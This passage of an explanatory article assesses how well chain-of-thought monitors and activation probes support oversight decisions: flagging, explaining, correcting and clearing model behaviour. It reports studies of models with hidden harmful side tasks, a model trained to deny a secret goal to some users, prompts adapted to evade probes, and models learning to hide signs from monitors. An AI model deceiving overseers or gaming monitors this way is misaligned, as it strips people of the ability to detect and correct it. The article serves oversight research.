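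The 42% probably understates the jury's usual accuracy, because the researchers chose many cases that a monitor had got wrong. When it only had to separate correct explanations from the rest, a jury with models from three companies also did better than always guessing the most common grade. Still, two human experts agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either, so the material allowed better judgements than the jury made. A monitor's failure is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues more generally that a monitor needs informative reasoning but can still fail to extract or use the information.

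The second case study had the opposite result. The prompt for DeepSeek-14B included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option on a multiple-choice question. On 48 questions, the model switched from the right answer to the professor's. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test of changed and unchanged answers. But every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right, so checking the answers against the answer key would also have classified all 22 correctly.

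To find where the hint took effect, the researchers copied activations from runs without the hint into runs with it. None of the seven versions of this test reliably identified a place where the copy restored the right answer more in the changed cases than in the controls. The monitor had succeeded even though the mechanism behind the behaviour remained unknown. The written reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the selected cases, but a mention doesn't establish how the hint affected the answer.

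### Marking each link

Based on these results, Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on, such as the link from the model's computation to its written reasoning, and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. Under this rule, a conclusion is justified only if the evidence supports every link it needs. If at least one link is assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is conditional. Links with inconclusive test results also count as unsupported, so an unsupported link is not necessarily false.

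In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Based on the evidence from the second case study, the university may use the monitor to flag similar cases. It may treat the assistant's answers as based on the written reasoning only if this link holds. It may not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

The rule is useful, but a link can look well supported when the comparison is too easy. Li and colleagues mark their monitor as supported because its score of 22 out of 22 is better than chance, though they also report that using the answer alone would do as well. The comparison should be with the best simple alternative, which for an activation probe is usually a text classifier or a check of the final answer.

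The rule gives different results for CODI depending on what the overseer wants to do. The evidence comes from Ferreira and colleagues and from Cywinski and colleagues' experiments on three-step arithmetic.

| Decision | Link it needs | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an answer that relied on a hint | The probe detects reliance on new data | 0.87 on new maths problems, 0.74 on new social questions | Supported for maths, weaker elsewhere |
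| Explain an answer by an intermediate value | Another value in the state produces the matching answer | Swaps produced the predicted answer much more often than controls did | Supported for these problems |
| Correct a wrong answer | Writing in the right value repairs the answer | Swaps could change an answer, but the model often kept its original one | Assumed |
| Clear the model of other influences | The record leaves out nothing decisive | With the question's numbers blurred, the original states gave about 20% accuracy, compared with 55% normally | Unsupported |

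### Flagging a case

A monitor's flag only sends a case for a closer look, so it doesn't matter whether the monitor detects a real reasoning step, an unused copy of one, or a clue in the wording, as long as the monitor keeps working on new data.

That condition is hard to meet. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts did poorly on long ones. New probe designs improved detection in long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data, and attackers could still evade them by adapting their prompts.

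In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had more success with transfer. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, about half of which contained a statement that the model should know is false, and tested them on AI agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent caught more of the harmful steps than monitors that read the agent's actions. For the largest Qwen model, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. But the researchers set the alarm threshold on the test data, so a deployed probe might have a different false-alarm rate.

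Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when bad cases are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 cases are bad, and a monitor detects 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 90 bad cases, misses 10 and raises 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false alarms. If $\pi$ is the share of bad cases, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8.3\%.$$

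On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, 98.9% of the same monitor's flags would be right. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used balanced test sets like this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, and found that when only one to ten bad examples are available for training, adding many harmless ones usually improves a probe. Overseers still have to work out how many false alarms the probe would raise in the traffic they expect.

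Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it detects by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. Here the score is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. Because the score doesn't depend on how rare bad cases are, it is suitable for comparing monitors on different models, but it doesn't measure how many flags someone will have to check.

The table compares three monitors on the same 100,000 cases. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for the AI company Reflection AI, and the rates in the second row come from their 2026 paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*.

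| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad cases flagged | Bad cases missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 93.1% | 5% | 93 | 7 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

The second row is only a rough illustration. Alfano and colleagues measured detection on parts of conversations but set the false-alarm limit on whole conversations. The harmless conversations they used to set it were hard to tell from harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. A monitor that read the text caught 72.7% of the harmful parts at the same limit, so the activations were useful even when the text was available.

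A second, more expensive monitor can reduce the cost of checking more than a thousand flags to find 90 bad cases. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about one fiftieth as much.

Suppose a second monitor checks the 1,089 flags in the worked example and keeps 90% of the bad cases and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 bad cases and about 50 harmless ones for people to review, while the number of missed bad cases rises from 10 to 19. The benefit could be smaller if both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless cases. With latent reasoning, the second monitor has no written steps to check, so a reviewer may get a flag with no stated reason.

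### Explaining a decision

A reviewer who asks why the model gave an answer needs to know what the answer depended on. To explain the answer by an internal step, the reviewer therefore needs evidence of state-side counterfactual sensitivity, which Cywinski and colleagues tested by swapping intermediate values in CODI. Decodable content isn't enough, because the model may not use what a probe finds. Causal necessity isn't enough either, because it doesn't establish which step the state holds.

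Some explanations don't need this test. An overseer can find out whether a hint changed an answer by running the model again without it, which is how Ferreira and colleagues labelled their cases. Rerunning the model is simpler and more reliable than interpreting a latent state. But it can't identify the steps between the hint and the answer, and it may be impractical for an agent whose earlier actions have changed its surroundings.

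Another objection is that a good explanation only has to help people predict what the model will do. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measure faithfulness in this way. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer to it, then predicts the first model's answer to a related question. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the written reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

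$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

This is a sensible measure for predicting similar cases, but it doesn't establish what caused the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason more briefly, and the score fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. One model had almost always predicted diabetes from a patient's glucose level, which matched its stated reasoning. After training, it still listed glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers varied when it was asked about the same patient again, and its score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The measure would give a low score even to a perfect description of a partly random decision, and it could give a high score to a copy of the deciding step that the model didn't use.

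Running interventions on every decision is impractical. A compromise is to test a reader thoroughly on one type of problem, then use it on similar problems without repeating the intervention. The link between state and answer is then assumed in each individual case, and the explanation should include that caveat. The range of similar problems has to be fairly narrow, because Munigety found that features of GPT-2 Small lost much of their effect on the answer when the prompts changed.

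### Correcting a decision

Even when a probe correctly detects that a model is about to state something false, pushing the activation along the probe's direction may do nothing to fix it. In *Detection Without Correction (2026)*, probes could detect hallucinations (made-up statements), but steering along the probes' directions corrected 0% of them, in models of several sizes and designs.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control (2026)* reports two directions that separated real from fake items almost perfectly, but neither was close to the direction used to change the model's behaviour (their cosines with it were 0.12 and −0.06, where 1 would mean the same direction). The two were also nearly at right angles to each other. A model can therefore have several directions that are good for detection, and a researcher who finds one of them may not have found a way to control the behaviour.

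The gap is smaller in some models. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action (2025)*, probes detected empathy almost perfectly in both Qwen and Dolphin. Steering succeeded 65.3% of the time in Qwen. In Dolphin, it succeeded 94.4% of the time when adding empathy but broke down when removing it. Detection scores wouldn't have predicted these differences, so anyone who plans to correct a model by editing its states has to test the edit itself.

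The test should include harmless cases, because most flagged cases may be harmless. In the worked example, if an overseer applied an edit to all 1,089 flagged cases and it damaged the answers in 10% of the harmless ones, that would be about 100 answers damaged and at most 90 repaired.

An edit can correct a model without acting on a faithful record of its reasoning. Makelov and colleagues' small network had a value that was always zero unless edited, but editing it could change the output. A developer could use a value like this to correct a model, but not to explain it.

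Overseers can often avoid editing a model's internal states. They can withhold a flagged answer, ask the model to look up the facts or pass the case to a person. These responses only require detecting a possible problem. Developers can also fix the training data. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations led Anthropic's researchers to mistranslated training examples, and they could confirm the problem by reading those examples, without intervening on a state.

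### Clearing a model

Finding a legitimate reason for an answer doesn't rule out other reasons, such as the candidate's gender in Herrmann and Levinstein's hiring example. Clearing the model therefore requires a complete record of its reasons, but reading what a state contains can't show that nothing is missing.

If a monitor doesn't flag a case, that is some evidence that the case is fine. In the worked example, 10 of the 98,911 unflagged cases are bad, so the chance that a case is bad falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900 when the monitor doesn't flag it. That may be enough to let an ordinary answer through, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model never misbehaves. Ten missed cases could also be far too many if each could do serious harm.

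The calculation also assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to the misbehaviour in question. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny that it had this goal. It behaved normally with free users. A probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in both cases.

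The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe worked correctly, because they designed it to detect statements the model takes to be false. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have cleared the model.

Emmons and colleagues measure coverage, which is close to completeness. A language model scores written reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.4% of the maximum score on difficult problems it had solved. The test needs written reasoning, so it can't be applied directly to latent states. It also doesn't establish which considerations decided the answer. In the hiring example, the comparison of experience could be enough to justify the recommendation even if gender had decided it.

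Translating the states into English doesn't reliably reveal what influenced an answer. In Denamganaï's test, none of the descriptions mentioned the hints that had changed the model's answers. A better approach is the completeness test described earlier, which varies one possible influence at a time while holding the recorded steps fixed. To test a monitor, researchers can plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many it misses.

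An overseer can apply this criterion even though the list of possible influences on a model has no end. The overseer can rule out particular influences for a particular range of inputs, and limit what the model is allowed to do outside that range.

### The case for one strict standard

In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues argue that written reasoning helps people spot unsafe behaviour only if it is faithful. Requiring faithfulness for every use would also stop people from using weak evidence to support more than it can. Without that requirement, a company might install a probe to flag suspicious cases and later cite it to explain a decision to a customer.

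A better argument for the strict standard is that a faithful record could reveal a problem nobody expected, while a monitor looks for behaviour that someone has specified. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' test environments, the probe needed a follow-up question that mentioned a hidden side task, because less specific questions caused false alarms over long runs. Someone who doesn't know what to ask would benefit more from a readable account of the reasoning.

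That is a good reason to keep working on faithful records, but not to reject every monitor that lacks one. The non-profit research group METR says in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that consistent faithfulness is a very high bar that most safety analyses might not need. Requiring faithfulness wouldn't guarantee detection either. The jury in the first case study by Li and colleagues misjudged many explanations even though it had the reference answers, and it could have made the same mistakes even if every explanation had been faithful.

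Publishing the evidence for each use separately addresses the risk that evidence for one use will be taken as support for another. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report the faithfulness of written reasoning and the success of monitors as separate indicators. It found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed the full set of indicators it recommends.

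### Why the tests have to be repeated

If developers reward a model whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong, the model can learn to hide the signs the monitor detects while continuing to misbehave. Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence of this risk for both written reasoning and activation probes. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on its models' written reasoning, partly because monitoring depends on that reasoning staying informative.

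Training that doesn't involve a monitor can also cause changes. Coconut's answers became less responsive to edited puzzles as its accuracy rose. In experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, training for shorter reasoning usually lowered the faithfulness score, while monitors mostly remained able to detect outside influences. A developer who retested only the monitors would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

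A mark of "supported" therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested. After further training, developers should repeat the tests that each use depends on, with new cases and at least one reader that was not involved in the training.
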